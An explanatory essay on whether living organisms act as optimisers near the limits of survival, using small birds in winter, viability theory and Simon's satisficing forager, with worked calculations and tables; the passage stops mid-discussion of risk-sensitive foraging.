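# Do organisms behave as optimisers near the limits of survival, and how much slack do they have?

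## Survival limits, optimisation and slack: the terms of the question

An organism stays alive only while certain quantities, including its energy reserves, body temperature and water content, remain within limits. It usually has many ways to stay alive when it is far from all of these limits, but may have only one when it is close to one of them. Biologists often model organisms as optimisers, meaning that they predict behaviour by working out which available option is best by some measure, such as energy gained or offspring left. The need to survive can be enough to determine what a living organism does at a limit, but not farther away, where researchers dispute both how much freedom organisms have and whether their behaviour is the best by any measure.

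Small birds in winter are a standard case. The smaller a warm-blooded animal is, the more surface it has per gram, and the more energy per gram it burns to stay warm. Winter also brings short days and scarce food, according to *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, a review of the tit and chickadee family. In *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter*, Brodin, Nilsson and Nord (2017) modelled such a bird, weighing 10 to 13 grams and with eight hours of daylight to feed in. They assumed that it burns 45 kilojoules (kJ) a day at rest, which their appendix, *Justification of parameter values*, converts to 30 kJ over the 16-hour night. About 0.8 grams of fat hold that much energy. The bird can cut its overnight energy use by up to 30%, to about 21 kJ, by letting its body temperature fall, but a cold bird reacts more slowly to a predator.

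If the bird has 36 kJ of fat, two hours of light left and good weather, it can sit in cover until dusk, burning about 4 kJ, and still last the night at its normal temperature. It can also feed, intensively or cautiously, and then either stay warm or let its temperature fall. Unless a predator kills it, it survives the night whichever it does. If the same bird has only 14 kJ, its survival depends on how it forages. In the model, a lean bird gains a net 4 kJ or so per hour from intensive foraging and roughly 1.5 kJ from cautious foraging, which exposes it less to predators. Two hours of intensive foraging bring it to about 22 kJ, just enough to survive the night if it also lets its temperature fall. If it forages cautiously instead, it reaches only 17 kJ and dies before dawn.

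The edge claim, which generalises from the bird with 14 kJ, is that behaviour close to the limit of survival must look like constrained optimisation. Constrained optimisation means choosing, from the options that satisfy given limits, the one with the best value of some quantity. The interior claim, which generalises from the bird with 36 kJ, is that most organisms spend most of their time where many behaviours would let them survive.

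Either claim can be true without the other. If wild birds reached mid-afternoon with 14 kJ every winter day, the edge claim could be true and the interior claim false. If they nearly always had 36 kJ, the interior claim would be true, but the edge claim could still be false, because the few birds that did run short might carry on as before and die. The force of "must" in the edge claim depends on which birds it covers. If it covers only those still alive the next morning, the claim is close to a truism, since any bird that did something else will have died. If it covers all the birds that run short, the claim is a prediction that an observer could refute by seeing hungry birds rest when they had to feed.

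The interior claim concerns how many behaviours are survivable, and how often. It leaves open whether the bird with 36 kJ chooses among its options well, badly or at random. Brodin and colleagues describe a similar contrast in their model. At the baseline level of food, their bird forages through all eight hours of light. Once its rate of gain rises by more than 10%, it can "make strategic decisions", such as resting or giving up the nightly drop in body temperature, and at double the baseline it rests until about eleven in the morning. These are computed best policies for an imaginary bird, so they show how one set of rules can produce both regimes, but not how often real birds are in either.

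### Essential variables and the viable region

The vocabulary for limits of this kind goes back to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who in *Design for a Brain* (1952) wanted a definition of survival that an experimenter could apply by observation alone. An animal's matter and energy persist after it dies, so there is no obvious physical distinction between a live horse and a dead one. Ashby proposed that an animal is alive as long as certain variables stay within physiological limits. A man soon dies if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, but cutting his hair from four inches to one does not affect his survival.

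Ashby called variables essential if they are closely tied to survival and depend on one another, so that a marked change in one sooner or later leads to marked changes in the rest. For example, when a rat's pulse stops, its breathing stops soon after, and its temperature falls to that of the room. To find a species' essential variables, an experimenter starts animals in a variety of states and observes which disturbances fade and which grow until the animal has turned into something quite different. This method ranks variables by importance only roughly, but Ashby thought that was sufficient.

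The limits on the essential variables enclose the viable region, the set of possible states in which the organism is alive. Ashby gave limits of about 0.06% and 0.18% for the concentration of glucose in the blood. If glucose is plotted on one axis and body temperature on the other, with fixed limits for each, the region is a rectangle. Every further variable adds a dimension.

Behaviour is adaptive, in Ashby's sense, if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. His examples include shivering, a cat keeping its distance from a fire and a man putting a roof over his head. The definition does not require maximising anything. A glucose level of 0.10% is neither better nor worse than one of 0.12%, as long as the animal stays within its limits. Ashby wondered whether survival could be the only standard, and asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was the better adapted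 of the two. He found the question hard and restricted himself mainly to simpler creatures.

An organism dies at the boundary of the viable region, but its death may be certain well before it gets there. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) distinguishes dying, a process inside the region, from death, the event at its boundary. If the bird had carried 10 kJ at mid-afternoon, it would have been dying in this sense, since even two hours of intensive foraging would have left it short of energy. Removing all such doomed states leaves the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one course of action stays within the limits for good (Aubin and Frankowska, 1989, *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions*). The boundary of the kernel is the viability limit, or edge, and the part away from the edge is the interior.

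### Binding constraints

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how limits shape a choice. The bird has four hours of light, which it divides between *x* hours of intensive foraging, *y* hours of cautious foraging, and rest. Each hour of intensive foraging adds 4 kJ and carries a 3 in 10,000 risk that a predator kills the bird. Each hour of cautious foraging adds 2 kJ and carries a 1 in 10,000 risk. Rest adds no energy and carries no risk.

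The bird cannot forage for more hours than there is light, so *x* + *y* ≤ 4. It must also gain at least the energy *E* that it still lacks for the night, so 4*x* + 2*y* ≥ *E*. Let the bird minimise its risk, 3*x* + *y*, within these limits.

If the bird lacks 6 kJ, the safest plan is three hours of cautious foraging and one of rest, because cautious foraging carries less risk per kilojoule. The energy limit is binding, meaning that the best plan changes if the limit loosens or tightens slightly. If the bird needed 5 kJ instead of 6, it could forage for half an hour less and take half a unit less risk. The daylight limit is not binding, because the bird already has an hour to spare and a few more minutes of light would not lower its risk.

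If the bird lacks 12 kJ, four hours of cautious foraging bring in only 8 kJ. It has to switch two of those hours to intensive foraging, each switch adding 2 kJ and 2 units of risk, and both limits now bind. The table gives these two cases and the extremes on either side. Its second column gives the share of plans that meet the energy need, counting every possible division of the four hours as a plan.

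| Energy still needed | Plans that meet the need | Safest plan | Risk per 10,000 | Risk saved by one more hour of light | Risk saved by needing 1 kJ less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5 kJ to spare | 100% | 4 h rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 kJ | 72% | 3 h cautious, 1 h rest | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 12 kJ | 12.5% | 2 h intensive, 2 h cautious | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 kJ | One plan only | 4 h intensive | 12 | 1 | 1 |

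At 16 kJ, no plan would keep the bird alive if either limit were any tighter. Its aim of avoiding predators also no longer affects what it does. A bird that put on as much fat as it could would spend the afternoon in exactly the same way.

### Kinds of slack

Slack is the room to behave differently without dying, and the second column of the table is one way to measure it. It shrinks from everything to a single point as the need for energy grows. The essay *Slack in Cells, Slack in Brains* defines the word more strictly, as "absence of binding constraints on behavior". By that standard the bird that lacks 6 kJ has no slack in its energy, since the energy limit binds, although nearly three quarters of its possible plans would see it through the night. The two measures differ because a limit binds only relative to some aim, here the avoidance of predators, whereas the number of survivable plans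 is the same whatever the bird is aiming at. (In another essay, *Studies On Slack* (2020), the word stands for an absence of competition.)

Fitness slack, the room to behave differently without a noticeable loss of expected reproductive success, can be much narrower than survival slack. The bird that lacks 6 kJ could forage intensively for all four hours and still have enough energy for the night, at a predation risk of 12 in 10,000 instead of 3. The difference is tiny on one afternoon, but over a hundred such afternoons the cautious bird has a 97% chance of escaping predators and the other bird 89%. *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism* sets out the theory of optimal body mass, which rests on a similar trade-off, in which fat protects a bird from starvation but makes it slower to escape a hawk. A bird far from starvation may therefore still lose fitness by carrying the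 wrong amount of fat.

Fitness slack can also be wide, even for an organism that performs almost as well as physics allows. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) argues that performance near an optimum often depends strongly on some combinations of an organism's properties and only weakly on others. Individuals can differ greatly in the combinations that matter little and still perform nearly alike, so variation among them is poor evidence that a population is far from its optimum.

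Spare capacity is the amount by which an organ, cell or time budget exceeds its usual load. For example, the bacterial cell in *Slack in Cells, Slack in Brains* has free space for more ribosomes (the structures that make its proteins) when food is plentiful, and for waste it cannot yet excrete. Spare capacity often gives an organism survival slack, but only where that capacity is what limits the organism. A bird that lacks 16 kJ may have a heart and lungs that could handle twice their present load and still have only one way to spend the afternoon, because it is short of daylight.

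### Three meanings of "optimiser"

An as-if optimiser is a system whose behaviour an optimisation model predicts, whatever goes on inside it. When Brodin and colleagues write that a bird "should" forage until dusk, they mean that the best policy in their model has it do so, not that a blue tit solves their equations. Agreement between a model and behaviour also does not establish what causes the behaviour. *The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025) recounts an example from linguistics. In 1949 George Kingsley Zipf attributed the uneven frequencies of words to speakers' economy of effort, and Benoit Mandelbrot put the idea into equations. A few years later Herbert Simon derived similar frequencies from a process of random growth that assumes no purpose.

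Calling an organism an "optimiser" can also be a claim about history, that natural selection has shaped one of its traits for some quantity. Ashby used shivering to distinguish a species' acquisition of a mechanism over many generations from an individual animal's use of it on a cold day. Biologists usually have to guess which quantity selection favoured. Their models maximise what Gyllenberg, Metz and Service describe as a presumed stand-in for fitness, such as bone strength or rate of energy intake. If the guess is wrong, the model may fail even if strong selection produced the trait. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* takes the historical claim for granted for tits, assuming that because the birds are so small, selection on their winter foraging has been very strong.

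A searching optimiser itself compares options and picks the best. The forum post *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* contrasts such a system with selection. Selection works over thousands of generations on consequences that have already occurred, while a searching system has to model consequences that have not yet occurred. Children avoid stubbing their toes without working out how a stubbed toe would affect their chances of having offspring. Similarly, a bird that feeds whenever its fat falls below a fixed level might closely match an optimisation model without ever comparing two options, and its rule might be a product of selection.

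The edge claim requires only the as-if meaning of "optimiser". It is about how animals behave, and a bird with only one survivable plan behaves the same way whether it found that plan by calculation, by inherited rule or by luck. The interior claim requires no notion of an optimiser, because it is only about how many behaviours are survivable. People often add that behaviour in the interior is not optimised for anything. This can mean that no model that fixes the optimised quantity in advance predicts what the animals do, that fitness slack is so wide that selection has had little difference in fitness to act on, or that the animals do not compare their options. Evidence for one of these is not by itself evidence for the others.

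An organism satisfices if it takes the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term, had in mind creatures much simpler than an economist's rational agent, including a hypothetical organism that only has to find food before it starves.

A satisficing bird whose standard is enough energy to last the night behaves exactly like a risk-minimising bird when it is 16 kJ short, because only one plan meets the standard. When it is 6 kJ short, it may settle on any of a wide range of plans, with a risk anywhere between 3 and 12 in 10,000, and an observer who knew the safest plan could begin to tell the two birds apart.

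## The mathematics of staying alive: free choice in the interior, forced choice at the edge

The bird in winter had to gain a known amount of energy by dusk. But most of the time an organism has to stay alive indefinitely, so whether an action is safe depends on everything the organism could still do afterwards. Jean-Pierre Aubin and other mathematicians developed viability theory in the 1980s for such problems, to work out which actions keep a system within given limits without assuming that the system maximises anything.

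Aubin and Frankowska (1984), in *Heavy Viable Trajectories of Controlled Systems*, contrasted this approach with optimal control theory, the standard mathematics for finding the best course of action over time. They argued that optimal control tacitly assumes someone who runs the system, knows enough about the future to score every course of action, and makes all the decisions at the start. They were interested in economies, societies and evolving species, whose future environment nobody knows.

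### The viable actions in each state

Consider an organism with an energy reserve of *x* kJ, which dies if the reserve falls below zero. It burns *m* = 10 kJ per hour and takes in *u* kJ per hour, so the reserve changes at the rate *x*′ = *u* − *m*. At an intake of 4 kJ/h, for example, it loses 6 kJ every hour. (The numbers are invented.)

In Aubin and Frankowska's 1989 notation, this is a controlled system. Its state *x* changes at the rate *x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*), where the control *u* comes from *U*(*x*), the set of actions available in that state. The state must stay inside a set *K*, here all reserves of zero or more.

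Suppose for now that the organism can switch to any intake at any moment. While its reserve is above zero, it can take in any amount for a short while, including nothing. If its reserve is zero, it has to take in at least 10 kJ/h. The regulation map assigns to each state *x* its set of viable actions, *R*(*x*). Here *R*(*x*) contains every intake when the reserve *x* is positive, and only intakes of at least 10 kJ/h when *x* is zero.

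The exact definition of *R*(*x*) uses the set *T*(*x*) of directions in which the state can move from *x* without immediately leaving *K*. A direction *v* is in *T*(*x*) if a short step *hv* from *x* ends in *K* or outside it by a distance negligible compared with *h*. Formally, the lower limit of *d*(*x* + *hv*, *K*)/*h* must be 0 as *h* shrinks to 0, where *d* is the distance to *K*. Then *R*(*x*) = {*u* in *U*(*x*) : *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *T*(*x*)}.

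According to the viability theorem, *R*(*x*) is never empty if and only if every state in *K* is the start of at least one path that stays in *K* forever. The theorem has technical conditions. For example, *K* must include its own boundary, and if two rates of change are available in a state, every mixture of them must be available too. The theorem is useful because a mathematician can check *R*(*x*) once for each state instead of searching through endless futures.

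When some states fail the check, the viability kernel is the largest part of *K*, boundary included, that passes it. If the organism above could never take in more than 8 kJ/h, it would have no viable action at a reserve of zero. Even the largest reserve would eventually run down to zero, so its kernel would be empty.

The size of *R*(*x*) also measures survival slack. Aubin and Frankowska noted in 1984 that the more actions a system can choose from in each state, the more flexible and robust its regulation is.

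### Intake that changes slowly

No animal can change its intake instantly, since it has to find, reach and digest food. Suppose that intake can rise or fall by at most *c* = 2 kJ/h in each hour. The organism's state is now its reserve *x* and its current intake *u*, and its action is the rate *w*, between −2 and 2, at which it changes its intake. Aubin and Frankowska treated the same problem in different notation, using a quantity that must stay between 0 and 1 and whose speed can change only at a limited rate.

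If intake is below 10, the best the organism can do for its reserve is to raise intake at the full rate. It then needs (*m* − *u*)/*c* hours to reach 10 kJ/h. Its hourly loss shrinks steadily from *m* − *u* to zero over that time, so it averages half of *m* − *u*, and the total loss is (*m* − *u*)²/(2*c*). The organism is safe only if its reserve is at least that large:

*x* ≥ (*m* − *u*)²/(2*c*), for *u* below *m*.

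Starting from an intake of 4 kJ/h, the organism takes three hours to recover and loses an average of 3 kJ/h, so it needs a reserve of 9 kJ. With only 8 kJ, it will die even if it raises its intake as fast as it can, because its reserve runs out after two hours, when its intake has reached 8 kJ/h and is still rising.

The faster the organism can respond, the closer the edge lies to death. If it could change its intake by 4 kJ/h each hour, it would need a reserve of only 4.5 kJ, but at 1 kJ/h each hour it would need 18 kJ. If it could change its intake instantly, the threshold would disappear and the kernel would again be every reserve of zero or more.

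### The inertia principle

With exactly 9 kJ and an intake of 4, the organism has to raise intake at the full rate from now on. With 30 kJ it can keep intake at 4 for another 3.5 hours, losing 21 kJ, before it has to act. Aubin and Frankowska generalised this kind of delay into an inertia principle, which in its 1989 wording is to "keep the controls constant as long as they provide viable solutions". When a change becomes unavoidable, the control changes as slowly as survival permits. They call the resulting paths heavy, as in "heavy trends".

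Under the principle, the organism with 30 kJ holds its intake at 4 for 3.5 hours, until it has 9 kJ left. It then raises its intake at the maximum rate. Its reserve is 4 kJ when intake reaches 6, 1 kJ when intake reaches 8, and zero when intake reaches 10. From then on, its intake equals its expenditure and its reserve stays at zero.

Aubin and Frankowska worked out an economic example with the same structure. Consumption of a scarce good grows exponentially unless a price holds it back, and the price can change only at a limited speed. They found a "last warning" threshold, a level of consumption beyond which even the fastest permitted price rise can't keep consumption from exceeding its ceiling. On a heavy path, the price stays constant up to the threshold and then rises at the maximum speed, and consumption stops growing just as it reaches the ceiling.

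The inertia principle is a rule for picking one viable path out of many, and the viability theorem doesn't require an organism to follow it. As evidence that evolution might work this way, Aubin and Frankowska cited a study of 3,300 fossils from Lake Turkana in Kenya. Thirteen species of molluscs hardly changed for very long periods, then evolved quickly on two occasions, apparently when the lake's level dropped. The pattern resembles a heavy path, but Aubin and Frankowska had no estimate of where the molluscs' limits were, so we can't tell from the fossils whether the species changed only when their survival was at stake.

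Following the principle seems a poor choice for a single animal, since it uses up a comfortable reserve. If the organism with 30 kJ immediately raised its intake at the full rate, it would reach 10 kJ/h after three hours with 21 kJ left in reserve. It could also choose a course between these two. The table shows the options for an organism with an intake of 4 kJ/h. A "steady rise" means raising intake at one constant rate until it reaches 10 kJ/h and then holding it there. The last column counts all constant rates between 0 and 2.

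| Reserve | Longest wait before it must act | Slowest steady rise that works (kJ/h per hour) | Share of steady rises that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kJ | None | 2.0 | One rate only |
| 10 kJ | 10 minutes | 1.8 | 10% |
| 12 kJ | 30 minutes | 1.5 | 25% |
| 18 kJ | 1.5 hours | 1.0 | 50% |
| 30 kJ | 3.5 hours | 0.6 | 70% |
| 90 kJ | 13.5 hours | 0.2 | 90% |

Slack opens up quickly at first and then more slowly. Twice the minimum reserve is enough to make half of the steady rises survivable.

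### The barrier

De Doná and Lévine (2013), in *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, worked out where the edge of the kernel lies and how a system has to behave on it. They start with a particle that drifts towards a wall and can brake only with limited force. If it is moving too fast for its distance from the wall, it will hit the wall even at full braking force. The organism's reserve corresponds to the distance to the wall, its hourly loss to the speed, and *c* to the maximum braking force.

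They proved that the edge has two parts. One part lies on the limit, at points where the system can still turn back or move along the limit. For the organism, these are the states with no reserve and an intake of 10 kJ/h or more. The other part, which they call the barrier, lies inside the limits. For the organism, it is the curve *x* = (*m* − *u*)²/(2*c*), which runs from a reserve of 25 kJ at zero intake, through 9 kJ at 4 kJ/h, to no reserve at 10 kJ/h.

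Esterhuizen and Lévine (2015) explain in *Barriers in nonlinear control systems with mixed constraints* that once a system crosses the barrier from the inside, it is certain to break a limit later, and no path that respects the limits leads back in. Even a system exactly on the barrier can't return to the interior until it has touched the limit. An organism with 9 kJ and an intake of 4 therefore can't build a safety margin for the next three hours. It has to run its reserve down to zero before it can start to recover.

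On the barrier, the system's action satisfies what De Doná and Lévine call a minimum-like principle. At each point of the barrier, the arrow λ = (λ₁, λ₂) is perpendicular to the barrier and points out of the kernel. The organism's reserve changes at the rate *u* − *m* and its intake at the rate *w*. The sum λ₁(*u* − *m*) + λ₂*w* is positive if the organism is moving out across the barrier and zero if it is moving along it. By the principle, a surviving organism takes the action that minimises this sum, and the minimum is zero.

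The arrow turns as the organism moves along the barrier, following the equation λ′ = −(∂*f*/∂*x*)ᵀλ, where *x* is the whole state. At the point where the path meets the limit, the arrow points directly towards lower reserves, so λ = (−1, 0). Solving backwards from that point gives λ₁ = −1 throughout and λ₂ = −*s*, where *s* is the number of hours left until the reserve reaches zero. The sum is then (*m* − *u*) − *sw*.

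At 9 kJ and an intake of 4, *s* is 3 and the sum is 6 − 3*w*. The sum is zero if the organism raises its intake at the full rate of 2. For any slower rise it is positive, which means the organism is leaving the kernel. At half the full rate, for instance, the sum is 3. Setting the sum's smallest value to zero at every point gives *u* = *m* − *cs*, and adding up the hourly losses until the reserve runs out gives *x* = *cs*²/2. These two equations reproduce the curve (*m* − *u*)²/(2*c*), this time without first guessing that full effort is the best policy.

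The principle closely resembles Pontryagin's maximum principle, the basic condition for a best path in optimal control, but De Doná and Lévine point out that they start without any quantity to minimise. The resemblance is geometric, because Pontryagin's condition describes paths along the boundary of what a system can reach, and a system on the barrier can stay viable only by going to that boundary.

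Such a system nevertheless optimises a quantity, the organism's margin of survival. Each plan open to the organism has a lowest reserve that it would ever reach, and the margin is the highest of these lowest reserves. With an intake of 4, the margin is 21 kJ for an organism that has 30 kJ now, zero for one that has 9 kJ, and −4 kJ for one that has 5 kJ and is bound to die. De Doná and Lévine proved in general that a state is on the edge exactly when the margin is zero. At that point, only a plan that maximises the lowest reserve keeps the organism alive.

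### Edge points that leave a choice

The barrier ends at a reserve of zero and an intake of 10 kJ/h. There the organism can hold its intake at 10 or raise it at any rate up to 2. Only a cut in intake would kill it. The minimum-like principle does not single out an action at this point, because λ₂ is zero and *w* drops out of the sum.

An organism with no reserve and an intake of 12 kJ/h has even more freedom, because it could cut its intake at the full rate for 1.7 hours and still recover. It has more choice than an organism with a reserve of 9 kJ and an intake of 4 kJ/h. To find animals with only one way to survive, an experimenter would have to know how much reserve they had left, how fast it was changing, and how fast they could respond.

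The same can happen on the two sides of one problem. In Aubin and Frankowska's economic example, before they limit how fast the price can change, zero is the only viable price when consumption is zero. When consumption is at its ceiling, any price high enough to stop its growth is viable, with no upper limit.

Even the barrier can have corners where more than one action works. De Doná and Lévine give a made-up system with *x*₁′ = 1 − *x*₂² and *x*₂′ = *u*, where *u* lies between −1 and 1 and *x*₁ has an upper limit. The variable *x*₁ keeps rising until *x*₂ reaches 1 or −1. If *x*₂ is zero and *x*₁ is exactly 2/3 below its limit, the system can survive only by raising or lowering *x*₂ at the maximum rate. A bird halfway between two feeders, with just enough energy to reach either, has the same kind of choice. From a model of survival, we could predict that it flies straight to a feeder, but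 not which one.

### How much of the edge claim follows

The mathematics supports the edge claim most directly for an organism that is on the barrier, away from its corners, and survives. But the claim is about behaviour close to the limit, and just inside the barrier the organism can still do anything for a moment. With 10 kJ and an intake of 4, it could do nothing for ten minutes. It can't take things slowly for long, however, because any steady rise has to be at least 90% of the maximum. Close to the edge, then, behaviour has to look like optimisation over the whole recovery, here about three hours, but not from minute to minute. A researcher who watched the organism for five minutes might see no urgency and would be wrong to conclude that it had plenty of slack.

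An organism on the barrier is also free to do anything that does not affect the limit it is up against. If it has plenty of water in its body and drinking takes no time away from feeding, the arrow λ has no component in the direction of water, so drinking does not change the sum the organism has to minimise. It might have exactly one viable rate of feeding and complete freedom over when it drinks, which way it faces and which of two equally good plants it eats.

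This separation no longer holds when the limits on an action depend on the organism's condition. Esterhuizen and Lévine extended the theory of barriers to such cases. Suppose, for example, that hunger weakens the organism, so that its intake can't exceed 6 kJ/h plus 1 kJ/h for every kilojoule in reserve. It then needs 4 kJ in reserve to take in 10 kJ/h, and the edge at an intake of 4 kJ/h moves from 9 kJ to 13 kJ. An organism that starts on this edge ends up with 4 kJ in reserve and an intake of 10 kJ/h, and it is stuck there because it is too weak to eat more and would starve if it ate less.

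An organism on the barrier can still do the wrong thing and die, and a researcher who sees only survivors can mistake the effect of such deaths for skill. Suppose that many organisms all have an intake of 4 kJ/h, and that each picks a steady rise between 0 and 2 at random, regardless of its reserve. The average choice is 1. Among those that start with 30 kJ, 70% survive, and the survivors' average is 1.3. Among those that start with 10 kJ, only 10% survive, and their average is 1.9. A researcher who looked only at the survivors could conclude that the organisms respond more strongly the hungrier they are, and nearly perfectly close to the edge, even though none of them responds to hunger. A test of the edge claim therefore has to include the organisms that died.

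Different rules can produce the right behaviour on the barrier. An organism that raises its intake as fast as it can whenever it is losing energy will follow the barrier perfectly, without any information about where the barrier is. An organism that follows the inertia principle will do the same once it reaches the barrier. The two differ only in the interior, where the first starts to feed harder at once while the second carries on as before. The second has the harder task there because it has to start raising its intake at the right moment, which depends on its reserve, how fast it uses energy and how fast it can raise its intake.

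The margin of survival also differs from fitness. A parent that spends its last reserves on its young breaks the rule on the barrier, but it may leave more descendants than one that saves itself. In the interior, an organism that maximised its margin would raise its intake as fast as it could once it began to lose energy, even if the richest food was where predators hunted. Natural selection need not favour this behaviour, and the viability theorem doesn't require it.

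When losses are random, survival near the edge becomes a matter of probability. Suppose a cold spell will take between 0 and 10 kJ from the organism, with every amount equally likely. With an intake of 4 kJ and the best possible response, an organism with 19 kJ is sure to survive, one with 14 kJ has an even chance, and one with 9 kJ cannot survive. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, a 2010 paper, handles such cases by defining the kernel for a chosen level of confidence.

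*Stochastic reachability of a target tube* (Vinod and Oishi, 2018) similarly defines the set of starting states from which the chance of staying within the limits can exceed a chosen threshold. The definition in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* puts the organism's edge at 14 kJ for a confidence level of 50% and at 18 kJ for 90%, and the modeller chooses the level. If cold spells of unlimited severity kept coming, no state would be safe forever, so the modeller would also have to choose a period, such as one winter.

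When the edge is blurred, a mistake lowers the organism's chance of survival but doesn't always kill it. Half an hour's delay uses 3 kJ. At 14 kJ, that lowers the chance of survival from 50% to 20%, while at 22 kJ or more it makes no difference. If half of the organisms with 14 kJ delayed and half did not, two in seven of the survivors would have delayed. So in a world with accidents, survivors of a close call may not look like optimisers, even if most of those that did badly have died.

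### Fixed behaviour and several organisms

A state can belong to the viability kernel even if the organism would never take the action that saves it. McShaffrey and Beer instead studied equations that already include the organism's behaviour, so there is no action left to choose. They divided the viable region into states from which the organism never dies and "transiently viable" states, from which it lives for a while and then dies.

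The difference matters for the organism with 30 kJ and an intake of 4. Suppose it waits until its reserve has fallen to 5 kJ, then raises its intake at the full rate. It reaches that point after 4 hours and 10 minutes and dies an hour later. It started well inside the kernel, with many ways to survive, but its own rule made its state only transiently viable. Slack, in the sense of available options, doesn't protect an organism that doesn't use those options in time.

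To find the borders between such regions, McShaffrey and Beer look for points where a path just touches a limit and then recovers, and trace the path backwards. De Doná and Lévine construct their barrier in much the same way, except that they also have to find the best action at each step. McShaffrey and Beer tested their method on model cells that were not meant to represent real ones. One cell makes two molecules, each of which speeds up the other's production. It dies if the concentration of either falls below 0.1, and it bursts if their sum exceeds 20. The cell has a stable resting state at concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7, but from some starting points it bursts on its way to that state.

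In another model, the cell moves towards whichever food it needs for its scarcer molecule. McShaffrey and Beer simulated a million starting points at each of nine positions. They then found, by geometrical analysis, two thin regions of states in which the cell was doomed, which were too small to show up clearly in the simulations. The cell's way of moving is built into the equations, so the model can't show whether moving differently would have saved it.

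Their last model has two cells that affect each other. A by-product of cell 2 helps cell 1 make the molecule it lives on, while a by-product of cell 1 hinders cell 2. Each cell dies if the concentration of its molecule falls below 0.1 or rises above 10. Alone, cell 1 runs down or bursts from every starting concentration except an unstable balance point at about 2.5. Cell 2 can live alone if it starts above 3.15. From some starting points, the two cells settle into a state where both survive, but from others one dies first and the other then recovers or dies too.

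Cell 1 has the same limits whether or not cell 2 is alive, but it needs cell 2 to be alive to have a range of states from which it survives indefinitely. In this model, a biologist who measured only cell 1 could find out what would kill it, but not how close it was to the edge of that range.

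## Decision models in which running out of energy means death

Viability theory separates the actions that keep an organism alive from those that do not. When finding food depends on luck, few actions guarantee survival or death, so biologists instead calculate how much each action changes the chance of survival. The smaller the difference between the best action and the alternatives, the more slack the organism has.

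### A forager with short sight

Herbert Simon described an early model of this kind in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). His organism needs only food and can store enough energy for a limited number of moves. It lives on a network of paths where a few randomly placed junctions hold food, and it can see only a few moves ahead. If it sees food, it goes there and eats. Otherwise, it moves in any direction and looks again. In *a short story by herbert simon*, posted online in 2020, a man called Hugo searches a maze of rooms in the same way. When he is hungry, he looks through the glass doors for a dining table up to five or six rooms away, and if he sees none, he walks into another room.

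Let *p* be the share of junctions with food, *d* the number of paths leading on from each junction, *v* the number of moves the organism can see ahead, and *H* the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves. Each move brings *d*ᵛ new junctions into view. The organism has *H* − *v* moves in which to spot food, because it needs the last *v* moves to reach it. It starves only if every junction it sees in that time is bare, so

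*P*(survive to the next meal) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* = (*H* − *v*)*d*ᵛ.

In Simon's example, 1 junction in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each junction, and the organism sees three moves ahead and has 100 moves to spot food. It therefore sees 100,000 junctions, and the chance that none of them has food is about 1 in 22,000 (Simon's rougher arithmetic gave 1 in 10,000). A blind organism wandering at random for 100 moves would find food only 1% of the time. If the organism could see four moves ahead, its risk of starving would practically disappear. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a simulation loosely based on the model, also shows that sight and fairly direct movement are important where food is rare.

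Simon then gave his organism several needs. He concluded that it could meet them all with simple rules, such as going to whatever it needs when it sees it, without a utility function to compare the importance of different wants.

The organism in his example also has plenty of spare time. It can make 103 moves between meals, and on average it needs about 11 to spot food and three more to reach it. But it can't safely use all the spare time whenever it likes. If it rested for the first 50 of its 100 searching moves, its risk of starving before the next meal would rise from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 150. Over a thousand meals, an organism that always starts searching at once has a 96% chance of survival, while one that always rests first has about a 0.1% chance.

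The simple rule works well partly because the environment is generous. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in bounded rationality, Simon's theory of how agents with limited abilities choose. If only 1 junction in 100,000 had food, an organism following the same rule would starve before its next meal 37% of the time. More elaborate calculation would hardly help it, because the food is scattered at random and nothing indicates which path to take. Simon's example shows that an organism can do well without calculating, but not that a simple rule would do as well where better planning could find more food.

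### The energy budget rule

All the food in Simon's model is equally good. In the early 1980s, biologists turned to animals that have to choose between a steady source of food and a variable one with the same average yield. In 1981 David Stephens worked out the best choice for a small bird that must build up enough energy by dusk to survive the night.

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, give the derivation. The bird's reserve at dusk follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The bird needs a reserve of *R*. Its chance of survival is

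*P*(survive) = Φ((*μ* − *R*)/*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Since Φ rises with *z*, the bird does best by making (*μ* − *R*)/*σ* as large as possible. Both sources give the same *μ*, so only *σ* is left to choose. The derivative of (*μ* − *R*)/*σ* with respect to *σ* is −(*μ* − *R*)/*σ*². If *μ* is above *R*, the derivative is negative, so variation lowers the chance of survival. If *μ* is below *R*, it is positive, so variation raises the chance.

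Under the energy budget rule, a bird that expects to meet its need should take the steady food source, and a bird that expects to fall short should take the variable one. Stephens assumed that the bird uses one source all day. Houston and Rosenström (2023) write in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that the rule still holds if the bird can switch, as long as it compares its need with the reserve it can now expect to have at dusk.

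Suppose the bird needs 100 units of energy. The fixed source always leaves it with exactly the expected reserve, and the variable source leaves it with the same reserve on average, with a standard deviation of 20 units.

| Expected reserve at dusk | Survival with fixed source | Survival with variable source | Cost of the wrong choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
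| 60 | 0% | 2% | 2 |
| 80 | 0% | 16% | 16 |
| 90 | 0% | 31% | 31 |
| 110 | 100% | 69% | 31 |
| 120 | 100% | 84% | 16 |
| 140 | 100% | 98% | 2 |
| 200 | 100% | 99.99997% | 0.00003 |

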